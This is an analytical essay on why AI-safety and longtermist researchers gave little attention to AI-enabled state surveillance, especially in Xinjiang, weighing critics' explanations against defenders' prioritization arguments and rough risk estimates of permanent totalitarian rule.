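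Later work filled part of the gap. In a newer overview, 80,000 Hours cited *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the most extensive discussion it had found of whether a ruler could use AI to stay in power for the very long term. But that report is about AGI rather than the systems that police were already using. 80,000 Hours still knew of nobody who worked only on stable totalitarianism. It estimated that other organizations spent $10 million to $100 million a year on related problems such as protecting democracy, but thought almost none of them had considered how new technology could make a dictatorship permanent.

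Neglect should have made the topic more attractive by effective altruists' own criteria. Caplan explained why in a 2008 Econlib post, where he admitted that the book he had contributed to had not scared him. Suppose a danger has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of 7 billion people, and each life is worth $10 million. The expected cost is $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that danger would be worth $70,000, far more than most chapters cost to write. On this reasoning, even a researcher who doubted that permanent totalitarianism would ever happen had grounds to spend a few months studying it.

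Few existential-risk researchers who listed surveillance as a danger went on to study it, though their neglect is understandable. In 2018 Dafoe's center had almost a dozen people to cover war, trade, public opinion and the governance of AI, and he described the field as still working out which problems were most important and tractable. 80,000 Hours also doubted that one person could do much about the rise and fall of dictatorships.

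A study could have used evidence that human-rights groups had already gathered. Dafoe begins his paragraph on surveillance by asking how far AI will enable "cheap, extensive, effective surveillance," and by 2020 Xinjiang provided a partial answer. The system there was extensive but not cheap, because officials had to visit homes and answer the alerts, and its effectiveness depended on their work. Researchers asking whether AI could make totalitarianism last would have learned that the police still depended on a large, tired workforce, which more capable AI might replace.

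## The view that the field failed to see it

Many critics think researchers passed over this evidence because they did not recognize that it was relevant to their work. Some blame the field's idea of safety, and others blame its membership, reading habits or funding.

### Whose safety

ASPI's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, which accompanied the institute's study of Chinese AI, objects to how the term is used. Silicon Valley companies use "AI safety" for systems that reflect human values and protect well-being, so they would call a chatbot that encourages self-harm unsafe. ASPI wrote that "missing from this definition is a focus on protecting human society from government abuse." China's government has its own definition, which ranks the security of the regime above human well-being. A chatbot that told users about the camps in Xinjiang might well be unsafe by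 that definition, but neither definition covers software that helps the police detain people there.

Human-rights groups made similar complaints in 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit. Damini Satija of Amnesty International warned in *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) against letting "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" lead the summit at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. Sam Grant of the civil liberties group Liberty wanted the summit to deal with face recognition, saying in The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023) that "AI is already here and is already causing harm." Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reported that more than 100 organizations had signed a letter saying that the summit had marginalized the communities and workers most affected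 by AI.

These groups were criticizing a government's guest list and agenda, not alignment papers. Their criticism applies to the researchers only if officials got their idea of safety from the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* gives some support for that, since it describes how policymakers in Europe and America had turned to this community for solutions.

Critics in countries that import the technology go further. Liz Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks, which come from what a system can do (such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon), from deployment risks, which come from what institutions do with it. Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that a model can pass every test of its capabilities and still do harm where the courts are weak, because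 safety rules tend to assume that judges, regulators and reporters will act on the results.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a similar criticism of rules that apply only to developers who use more than a set amount of computing power. These rules are meant for the largest language models and can miss the specialized surveillance tools that companies export to Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Ghana, Morocco and Zambia have each spent over $250 million on safe city equipment from Chinese companies, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*.

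Surveillance is only a small part of some of this criticism. Orembo mentions it once, in a list, and gives examples about credit scores, welfare and medical translation. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, accuses the field of "privileging abstract future scenarios" but says far more about languages and benchmarks than about the police. A safety researcher persuaded by these essays might have started by testing chatbots in languages such as Swahili rather than by studying surveillance.

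### AlgorithmWatch and the long chain

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, tried to explain how people devoted to humanity's long-term future could neglect political repression. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) blame the way longtermists compare risks. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, and they often multiply an outcome's probability by its value. By that calculation, if trillions of future lives are at stake, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today.

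Repression could still add to existential risk indirectly. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human-rights violations erode democracy, which leads to coordination failures that leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI. They argue that longtermists may give it less attention because of a preference for risks with short causal chains, which are easier to model, and they call this a "methodological blind spot."

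Suppose each of the three steps has a 20 percent chance of following from the one before. The whole chain then has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent, chance of happening, which is close to the 1 percent that supposedly outweighs everything else. Longtermists should take the chain seriously by their own arithmetic. But if each step has a 5 percent chance, the total falls to 1 in 8,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and an analyst who disliked guessing might drop the problem without concluding that it was small.

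This is AlgorithmWatch's best argument, because it applies longtermists' own standard to them. It is also unproven, and Loi and colleagues acknowledge that establishing how common such biases are would take empirical research. It fits poorly with another of their objections, that longtermists give falsely precise estimates for unprecedented events. If nobody can estimate the risk from misaligned AI, it is hard to say that some other path is comparably plausible. The length of the chain also can't explain all of the neglect, since hardly anyone studied Dafoe's route from AI surveillance to robust totalitarianism, which has very few steps.

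### Who the researchers were and what they read

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed from its AI ethics team, described effective altruism as "an overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she wrote that its ideology was driving the research agenda in AI. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, a researcher who co-wrote *Decolonial AI* argued that harms institutions call unintended are often risks they are "blind to because of knowledge deficits" and because they have little contact with the people affected. African researchers contribute less than 0.05 percent of publications at AI conferences, according to Okolo.

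If the field's membership explains the gap, people from places with abusive police should put surveillance higher on their agendas. One good comparison is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which borrowed the three categories of risk in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. The international report gave surveillance no heading under malicious use. Segun and colleagues, who describe themselves as researchers and practitioners from Africa, put democracy and human rights first in that category and opened with face recognition. They cited activists' fears about cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, and a claim by Ugandan police that such cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects.

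Other evidence weakens this explanation. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) also concerns countries of the global south, but it examines how they can reduce the chance of misaligned AI, and recommends persuading their policymakers to worry about global catastrophe. Involving more governments may not help either, because a state that watches its people is unlikely to raise the subject on their behalf. India hosted the AI summit of February 2026, and Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) complained that the human-rights problems of Indian technology, including face recognition, had been "papered over."

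Critics also suspect that safety researchers seldom read human-rights reports. The best data measure collaboration rather than reading. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyzed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, labeling authors by the share of safety and ethics keywords in their work. About 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same group, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two groups.

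The separation is real but easy to overstate. Fifty-one percent of authors with at least two papers fell into a mixed category because their work matched keywords from both lists. Co-authorship also doesn't show what people read. A safety researcher could have read the reports on Xinjiang without writing a paper with anyone in ethics, and the conferences in the sample don't publish Human Rights Watch's investigations.

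Still, the field's habits made it easier to miss outside work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on earlier fieldwork to warn of heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and of a risk that everyone will come to think alike. In such a community, a report by an unfamiliar organization needs a trusted member to recommend it.

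Language was another, smaller barrier. According to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), Jeff Ding, an Oxford researcher who translated Chinese writing on AI, observed that most Chinese researchers could read English but few Western researchers could read Chinese. Most Western researchers would therefore have been unable to read procurement notices and company announcements. But Human Rights Watch had already translated such material, and it published its analysis of the police app in English.

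### Scenarios, money and distance

Safety researchers often start from a future system and work backward. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes long-term forecasting of AI's capabilities as common in the field. Someone trained to ask what an AI might do in 2040 may not see the relevance of a gas station that checks identity cards in 2017. This helps explain why the governance researchers who did discuss totalitarianism wrote about hypothetical regimes and seldom about Urumqi. Forecasting didn't require that focus, though, since forecasters often use present-day cases as evidence.

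The field's money also came from only a few funders. Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety, according to Loi and colleagues, who took the figure from a 2023 overview on the web forum LessWrong. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund financed many groups in the same network, until his exchange went bankrupt. A topic that two or three grant-makers overlooked could therefore go without support. But Open Philanthropy did not rule out surveillance as a subject, since it also funded the Georgetown center that studied Chinese surveillance.

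Loi and colleagues also suspect a commercial motive, because talk of superintelligence does not threaten AI companies' current business. That may help explain silence about copyright or working conditions. It explains silence about Xinjiang less well, because the main suppliers there were Chinese firms such as Hikvision, and an American AI company could have condemned these rivals without hurting its own business.

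The harms also fell mostly on people far from those working in the field. Bristow and colleagues quote a sharp version of this charge from the linguist Emily Bender, who describes elites as "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first." An engineer in San Francisco had little reason to fear a checkpoint in Kashgar, whereas extinction would affect the engineer too.

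Some of the surveillance was close by, so distance explains less than it first seems to. ARTICLE 19's *AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* describes the growing daily use of AI to watch people in public across Britain, where the Future of Humanity Institute had its offices. Western laboratories also had ties to the Chinese industry. In February 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a research partnership with SenseTime, a face recognition company that then held 49 percent of the surveillance firm SenseNets, according to China Digital Times. That October, China Change's *The Danger of AI Collaboration With China* warned Western researchers about such partnerships, citing a French institute's work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Few machine-learning researchers are likely to have read China Change, a human-rights website.

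### Three ways of not seeing

"Blindness" could mean several things, and each would leave different traces in the published record.

- **Ignorance:** Researchers did not know the facts. Their work would contain no citations to the evidence and no sign that anyone had come across it.
- **Disconnection:** They knew the facts but did not relate them to their own problem. Surveillance would appear in lists, footnotes and asides, with little research behind it.
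- **Exclusion by definition:** They understood their subject in a way that left surveillance out. Their agendas would cover the same ground before and after the findings, however strong the evidence became.

Ignorance does not explain the whole field's response to AI-enabled state surveillance. The *Wall Street Journal* described daily life under surveillance in "Twelve Days in Xinjiang" in December 2017, two months before Human Rights Watch's first account of the IJOP. Clarke (2021), in *Turning ghosts into humans*, links to that article and to later coverage in *Forbes*, the *New York Times* and the BBC. Dai reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war* that the United States was considering a blacklist of Chinese AI companies for their role in Xinjiang. In 2019, anyone who followed AI news would have had trouble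 avoiding the subject.

At least one person at the Future of Humanity Institute knew much more than newspaper readers did. Ding was the China lead in its governance program, which Dafoe co-directed. In *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, Ding translated accounts of a police technology fair in Urumqi in August 2017. The accounts indicated that Megvii had become an official technical supporter of a police video laboratory in the region. Ding also pointed readers to the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which argued that Xinjiang had become a testing ground for the security state.

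The newsletter is undated, but it recommends Dafoe's 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, so it probably went out around then. Dafoe discussed monitoring the public in the interview, but Ding listed it among the week's links without relating it to the police laboratory. Garfinkel, who worked in the same group, told a conference in 2018 that China's measures were not yet very significant. Individual researchers may therefore not have known facts that a colleague was translating.

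Disconnection seems to describe the governance researchers well. Dafoe wrote a paragraph on surveillance without naming a country, and the effective altruists' wiki rated the subject a high priority but included no case studies. A post on their forum, *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, shows the same disconnection with another present-day harm, algorithmic bias. Its author wanted to support Gebru but treated such bias as separate from the existential risk of unaligned AI decades later.

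*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) eventually connected state surveillance to existential risk. It used Feldstein's work and a 2018 AI Now Institute report to discuss how surveillance changes a state's power over its citizens, then argued that the rise of a stable repressive regime could count as an existential catastrophe under Toby Ord's definition. The main evidence had been public for about three years, and the argument needed no secret files or new methods, which suggests others could have made it in 2019.

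The view that surveillance was excluded by definition fits the alignment agendas better. The statements of scope from 2016 and 2021 are nearly the same, though the evidence from Xinjiang came out between them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer an explanation by distinguishing the concept of AI safety people believe they are using from the one they apply in practice. Researchers who accept the broad definition often still treat work on privacy, economic harm or distorted elections as marginal, and reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems.

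Whether this counts as a failure to see the problem depends on how a researcher came to adopt the definition. Critch and Krueger wrote their own and explained what it left out, so they clearly knew what they were excluding. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. That student might never hear surveillance described as a safety problem, and would then have excluded it without having decided to.

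### What silence can prove

Defenders of the field can fairly object that a lack of papers is poor evidence that researchers were unaware, because most people don't write papers about most of what they know. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 alignment researchers knew about Xinjiang in 2020, and that one in a hundred of those who knew wrote about it. Eight would have published something, but 792 of the remaining 992, or just under 80 percent, would also have known. The fact that a researcher hadn't published would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether they knew.

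Dafoe's colleagues in AI governance are easier to fault for silence than someone working on reward functions, because their job was to study how governments might use AI. Any of them who knew about the IJOP had a professional reason to mention it. Some existential-risk researchers also spoke up about present harms without making them their subject. At the time of the 2023 summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that a focus on frontier AI "must not detract from the crucial work" on human rights, fairness and privacy, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

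The history of the investigations also counts against explanations based mainly on background. Much of what outsiders know about AI surveillance comes from Human Rights Watch, Citizen Lab, IPVM and Carnegie, which are all North American organizations. Their staff lived far from Kashgar but saw what was happening there because finding out was their job. A Ugandan engineer hired by a laboratory to study reward functions would probably write about reward functions. Segun and colleagues could put face recognition first because they were writing their own agenda.

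## The view that it was left out on purpose

Defenders of the field can argue that its researchers knew about surveillance, compared it with misaligned AI, and decided that their work was needed more on misaligned AI. They can hold this view and still admit that the researchers had narrow backgrounds and reading habits.

At least one AI safety researcher, Dario Amodei, had considered state surveillance early. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, which later funded the field, published an initial review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It warned that governments could use machine learning to analyze the data they collect through surveillance. It also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had not focused on AI as a weapon or a means of social control, and said such risks seemed "potentially as important as the risks related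 to loss of control." Footnotes credit both points to conversations with Amodei, who approved the wording. A year later he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which left such matters to others.

### The case for working on alignment first

The argument starts from the risk that a misaligned AI might kill everyone, which nobody could reverse. Every totalitarian government that has fallen, by contrast, left people who could rebuild. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) explains that permanence matters so much to people who care about the distant future because most attempts to shape it "wash out" within years or centuries as later events undo them, but extinction lasts. She adds that human rulers usually have some use for other humans, while an AI with alien goals might have none.

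Some longtermists also hoped that solving alignment would lead to solutions to many other problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a plan to align a superintelligent AI first and then rely on it to solve humanity's other problems. Under that plan, working on surveillance would take time away from the alignment work that would eventually fix surveillance too.

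Alignment also had very few people working on it. According to Open Philanthropy, the two institutes it named each had about $1 million a year. Human rights work was an established profession with its own investigators, lawyers and donors, and its members documented abuses in Xinjiang without help from alignment researchers.

Alignment researchers also had no obvious skills to contribute to work on state surveillance. Describing Open Philanthropy's experience as a funder in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017) said that machine-learning departments already contained people who could work on alignment. For "strategic risks," which included governments misusing AI, he said that "we're not really sure how to build this field," because no academic discipline combined the necessary knowledge. An expert on reward functions had even less to offer research on police procurement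 in Urumqi, where the useful skills were reading Chinese tenders and finding witnesses.

Finally, better alignment would not stop a government from watching people. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that people would probably use a solution to alignment to build AGI "that follows human orders." Those orders could come from a police chief, and an obedient AI would not cut corners as Xinjiang's exhausted officials did.

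### Where the argument is weaker

The point about obedience supports the defenders less than it seems to. It explains why nobody offered alignment as a cure for surveillance. But if alignment research could strengthen a repressive government, the people doing it have a reason to study repression that most other scientists don't.

Defenders can reply that a dictator needs alignment as much as anyone does. A ruler who hands the police and army to an advanced AI that nobody can steer will lose power along with everyone else. The chance of a permanent AI-run tyranny is therefore

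P(tyranny) = P(control) × P(tyranny | control)

where "control" means that humans keep control of advanced AI. Two researchers might both put the last term at 10 percent. The pessimist, who sees only a 20 percent chance of keeping control, gets an 80 percent chance of losing it and a 2 percent chance of tyranny, a ratio of 40 to 1. The optimist, who sees an 80 percent chance of keeping control, gets 20 percent and 8 percent, or 2.5 to 1. They agree completely about dictators, yet only the pessimist has a strong reason to leave them to someone else. And the more progress alignment researchers make, the weaker that reason becomes.

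This reply also covers only advanced AI. The police in Hangzhou needed no breakthrough in alignment to search for Uyghurs.

Some longtermists dispute the argument from permanence. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, commented under Hutchinson's post that humans would probably survive a loss of control to AI, since keeping some alive would take almost none of an AI's resources. He concluded that AI safety is mostly about who guides the future, which makes a misaligned AI and a dictator who can't be removed more alike than the argument assumes. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also reject the idea that improving the long-term future amounts to reducing existential risk. They argue that early decisions about institutions and values could last too, even if none of them counts as an existential catastrophe. But both objections date from 2026, so a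 researcher choosing a topic in 2016 could hardly have answered them.

### How the ranking method works

A major funder first applied the method to AI in detail in May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy judged the field by importance, neglectedness and tractability. He wrote that advances in computer vision could "dramatically alter what sorts of surveillance are possible," but he attributed most of the cause's importance to "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at at least 10 percent. He also preferred risks that other people were neglecting.

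80,000 Hours, the career adviser, turned the three tests into something close to a calculation. 80,000 Hours (2017) redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. In simplified form, the three terms multiply:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Solvability is the share solved for a given percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one more dollar. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours scored each term logarithmically, so two extra points mean ten times as much.

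The 2015 budgets show how strongly this could favor alignment. An extra $1 million would have increased the two institutes' combined budget of about $2 million by 50 percent. If human-rights groups were spending $50 million on related work, the same gift would have increased their budget by 2 percent. The percentage increase for alignment would be 25 times larger, which adds nearly three points to its neglectedness score.

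In October 2024, 80,000 Hours posted a full profile of stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever, to the EA Forum. On scale, it thought the outcome could be as bad as extinction or worse, but put the chance below 1 percent. On neglectedness, it weighed the lack of full-time specialists against $10 million to $100 million a year in related spending. It was pessimistic about solvability because past regimes had fallen through war, resistance or a failed succession, and few people choosing a career can influence any of these.

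80,000 Hours therefore rated the problem "sometimes recommended," below its top priorities, and suggested that "maybe nobody's working on this problem for a reason." The forum version called it an "emerging challenge." This fits the defenders' description of the method, since 80,000 Hours took a problem closely related to state surveillance seriously, scored it, and ranked it below misaligned AI. The rating still means that 80,000 Hours thought some people should work on the problem.

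### A tenth as important

In 2023 a Chinese machine-learning practitioner, active among dissidents abroad, asked on the EA Forum whether others worried about totalitarian governments using AI alignment. The practitioner wrote that China's Zero-COVID policy, with its location tracking and an app that told people what they could do, had given people an early experience of such a future. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an alignment organization, replied that this was "very scary" and that this kind of risk was at least 10 percent as important as the AI takeover risks he worked on.

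The share of the field's effort that this would justify depends on how quickly extra people become less useful. Suppose takeover has an importance *w* of 10 and totalitarianism has a *w* of 1. If the *n*th researcher to join a problem adds *w*/*n*, the best split is 10 to 1, because another person would then add the same amount on either side. In a field of 300 researchers, about 27 would work on totalitarianism. If usefulness falls more slowly, as *w*/√*n*, the best split is 100 to 1, and about three would work on it. Everyone should work on takeover only if usefulness hardly falls at all.

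In the same 2026 comment, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and safety researchers still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labor into AI safety as into AI-enabled concentration of human power. Concentration of power includes takeovers by companies as well as governments, so work on repressive states presumably received less. On these rough figures, the field's allocation was at or below the share that Shlegeris's minimum implies under the first assumption, and possibly near the right share under the second.

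It would be unfair to treat a forum comment as a staffing plan. Shlegeris was answering a question about regimes with very powerful AI, and street cameras are only a small part of that. He may also have been judging only how important the problem is, not how much progress a researcher could make on it. If a researcher could make only a tenth as much progress on totalitarianism, the 27 people would fall to three. The comment also doesn't imply that Shlegeris himself was in the wrong job.

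### Whether the comparison came first

An argument can explain a choice only if people had it in mind when they chose. Open Philanthropy's 2015 document helps the defenders because it predates "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." But it ends with questions for further investigation, including how the risk from intentional misuse compares in size with the risk from losing control, so the funder had not made that comparison.

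Karnofsky only partly made this argument a year later. He ranked near-term surveillance below transformative AI, but he did not rank the misuse of transformative AI below accidents. He thought the damage from misuse could be "nearly limitless" and perhaps permanent, and suspected that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. His reasons for focusing on accidents had more to do with what a funder could usefully do. He thought researchers could start on technical problems at once, while people paid to discuss misuse might stir up alarm and provoke premature regulation. If accidents turned out to be easy to prevent, he expected attention to shift to misuse.

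So this was a deliberate choice, though partly for a different reason from the one defenders usually give. It also relied on a limited set of advisers. Karnofsky's team had recently tested his views in 25 conversations with AI and machine-learning researchers, including skeptics. A human-rights investigator might have questioned whether surveillance was a lower-stakes issue. Karnofsky did list the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

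Others made the comparison late or not at all. The two institutes had settled on their subjects before Open Philanthropy examined them. *Best problems to work on?*, a blog post about an early 80,000 Hours ranking, mentions human rights only as a potential problem not yet on the list. 80,000 Hours published its full profile of stable totalitarianism more than six years after Human Rights Watch first described the police system in Xinjiang, but the profile never mentions Xinjiang, and the totalitarian crimes it lists are all from the 20th century. It recommends Carnegie and Freedom House, two of the organizations that had counted AI surveillance systems, but as defenders of democratic institutions, and it notes that 80,000 Hours had not looked deeply at their work.

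Some people never made a comparison. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong admitted to not having thought about the danger of centralized power because it "didn't seem relevant to AGI risk," but had since come to think it highly relevant. This is only one person's account, but someone who had weighed the danger and set it aside would have described their thinking differently.

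Defenders have two good replies. The first is that a reason can be correct even if someone thinks of it after acting, so the late date of the 2024 profile doesn't show that the field had its priorities wrong. The second is that researchers don't each have to repeat the analysis. A graduate student who accepted an alignment grant in 2017 because Open Philanthropy had studied the options was relying on its comparison, as a patient relies on a doctor's knowledge of the alternatives. The second reply works only for topics that the funder had compared, and Karnofsky could not have weighed the evidence from Xinjiang in 2016 because it did not yet exist.

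### What counts as work on surveillance

Whether others already had surveillance covered depends on whom one counts. For stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours said the answer could be nobody, if only full-time specialists count, or a large fraction of the almost $1.2 trillion that NATO countries spent on their militaries in 2023. Its own figure of $10 million to $100 million falls between these and mostly covers work to protect democratic institutions. In its framework, 80,000 Hours had warned that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing "by defining it differently."

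*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes counting the people and money devoted to a particular solution instead of to the whole problem. This makes a large difference for surveillance. A very small team produced Carnegie's index of AI surveillance, for example. If work of that kind received $500,000 of a $50 million total, it would be 100 times more neglected than the problem as a whole, a difference of four points on 80,000 Hours' scale.

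Defenders can point out that the correction is easy to abuse. Nobody runs a program for one particular poor person, but that doesn't make helping this person better than helping the next. A narrower problem is also smaller. If AI surveillance accounts for 1 percent of the harm that human-rights groups fight and receives 1 percent of their money, considering it separately doesn't make it a better target. It becomes one only if its share of the harm, or of the opportunities for progress, is larger than its share of the money.

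There is some reason to think so for the link between today's surveillance and permanent rule. 80,000 Hours itself wrote that the paths to the worst outcomes were "not on the radar of basically any of the institutions" it had counted. Human Rights Watch investigated what the police were doing to people in Xinjiang and had no particular reason to ask whether such a system could last for centuries. The people who did study that question rarely studied Xinjiang. Counting all human-rights spending as work on the problem hides this gap, because it includes investigations that didn't address how long such a system could last.

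*Against neglectedness* makes the simpler objection that you learn much less from counting who works on a problem than from "even a shallow dive" into the problem itself. The rough count of who else was involved could have been a reason to spend a few weeks studying Xinjiang before deciding, but it was a poor substitute for that study.

The count also goes out of date. Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety by 2023, so "almost nobody works on alignment" was a much stronger reason to choose the subject in 2015 than eight years later.

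### Individual choices and the field as a whole

Each researcher can choose sensibly and the field can still end up with too few people on a subject. In the example of the 300 researchers, takeover is ten times as important as totalitarianism, and the *n*th person on a problem adds *w*/*n*. The first ten people to join alignment all choose well. The eleventh would add 10/11 there, slightly less than the 1 that the first person on totalitarianism would add. The 300th would add 10/300, or one-thirtieth as much as that first person, but would still choose alignment if they considered only which problem is more important.

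A difference in skill can justify the 300th researcher's choice. An engineer who would be less than a thirtieth as good at studying totalitarianism as at alignment should keep working on alignment. A gap that large is believable if the task is interviewing former detainees, but much less so if it is technical. Dewey illustrated misalignment with a picture of a panda altered to fool an image classifier, and people who can alter pictures that way know something about how face recognition fails. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) brought machine-learning and governance researchers at Oxford together to study surveillance and information control. One of the technical features they identify is "black-box inference," meaning that people can't see how a system reached its conclusion, a problem alignment researchers had been working on for years.

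Still, the engineers could do little to fill the gap. A person choosing a thesis topic can't see how 299 other people are about to choose, but a funder or career adviser can, and can recruit political scientists or Uyghur speakers instead of asking engineers to retrain. Open Philanthropy did some of this when it funded the Georgetown center that studied Chinese surveillance. Defenders can fairly cite that grant as evidence that the division of labor was real and that somebody was managing it. They have more trouble explaining the record of 80,000 Hours, which advised people on where they were needed but, as late as 2024, knew of nobody working full-time on the form of tyranny it thought might be worse than extinction.

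## Does today's surveillance raise the risk of permanent authoritarian rule?

Existential-risk researchers can reasonably leave surveillance to others only if today's police cameras and databases have little effect on humanity's distant future. If these systems make a permanent dictatorship noticeably more likely, the researchers were wrong by their own standard to neglect them.

### How surveillance could help a regime last

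Surveillance mainly weakens internal resistance, one of three forces that 80,000 Hours credits with ending totalitarian regimes (the others are war and failed succession). A protest depends on strangers learning that many others share their anger and will turn up. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes how AI can suppress dissent before it forms. Police may learn on Saturday about a protest planned for Sunday, and a face recognition camera at a bus stop can discourage organizers without leading to any arrests. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a game-theory model in which authoritarian governments use this preventive repression more often and more effectively as technology advances.

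Surveillance does less to counter the other two forces. A ruler can watch generals and possible heirs for signs of disloyalty, but domestic surveillance won't stop a foreign army. If each of the three forces has a 1 percent chance of ending a regime in any given year, the regime will last about 33 years on average. If perfect surveillance eliminated internal resistance, the average would rise to 50 years, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be about one in 600 million. A regime would have to overcome all three forces to become permanent.

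Caplan's estimates also depend heavily on pressure from other countries. He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained.

### Rough estimates of the chance

80,000 Hours names three conditions for stable totalitarianism to ruin humanity's future. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. The first condition is the easiest to imagine. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that autocracies outnumbered democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in twenty years, though few autocracies are totalitarian. No state has come close to meeting the other two. About a third of the world's people lived under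 communist regimes in the mid-1980s, but those regimes had powerful rivals and did not all answer to one government.

80,000 Hours guessed that, over the next century or so, there is a 25 percent chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 percent, or roughly 1 in 330.

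The 5 percent figure covers both gaining a decisive advantage over rivals and becoming entrenched. But 80,000 Hours also describes a route that doesn't require this advantage, in which a totalitarian government uses AI to hold one large country forever. It suggests that taking control of a powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The right-hand column below shows how the estimate might change for that route.

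| Step | 80,000 Hours' estimate | Holding one great power |
|---|---|---|
| Technology makes entrenchment possible | 25% | 25% |
| Someone tries it | 25% | 50% |
| The attempt succeeds | 5% | 20% |
| Overall chance | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The second column uses a higher chance of an attempt, because autocrats already govern large countries. It also uses a higher chance of success, because the regime only has to keep its rivals out, and nuclear weapons could help it do that. These figures are guesses too. Together they raise the overall chance eightfold, to 1 in 40 (2.5 percent). If the chance of success stayed at 5 percent, the overall chance would be about 0.6 percent.

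The outcome is also less bad than a global dictatorship. If the country held a sixth of humanity, a 2.5 percent chance of permanent dictatorship there would be about as bad as a 0.4 percent chance of a global one, which is close to the original estimate. Under Bostrom's definition, it might not be an existential catastrophe, since the rest of humanity would remain free. That changes if the country can shape what everyone else does, for example by influencing how people govern space.

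### Althaus's objections

David Althaus, who has co-written work on the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, commented on an earlier version of the profile, in which 80,000 Hours multiplied chances of 10, 3 and 1 percent to get about 1 in 30,000. Althaus agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control most of humanity's future. But he thought there was a considerably higher chance, perhaps more than 1 percent, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a significant share of it and cause enormous suffering.

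80,000 Hours had assumed that most other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. He guessed that autocracies produce 20 to 25 percent of the world's economic output. A simple extrapolation would give them the same share of the future, but it assumes that they never reform, which is the point in dispute.

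Another commenter objected that today's autocracies share no ideology and would probably drift apart, as the victors of the Second World War did. Althaus thought their common hostility to Western democracy might hold them together. Even if they drifted apart, the individual regimes could survive, as the Soviet Union did for more than four decades after its wartime alliance ended.

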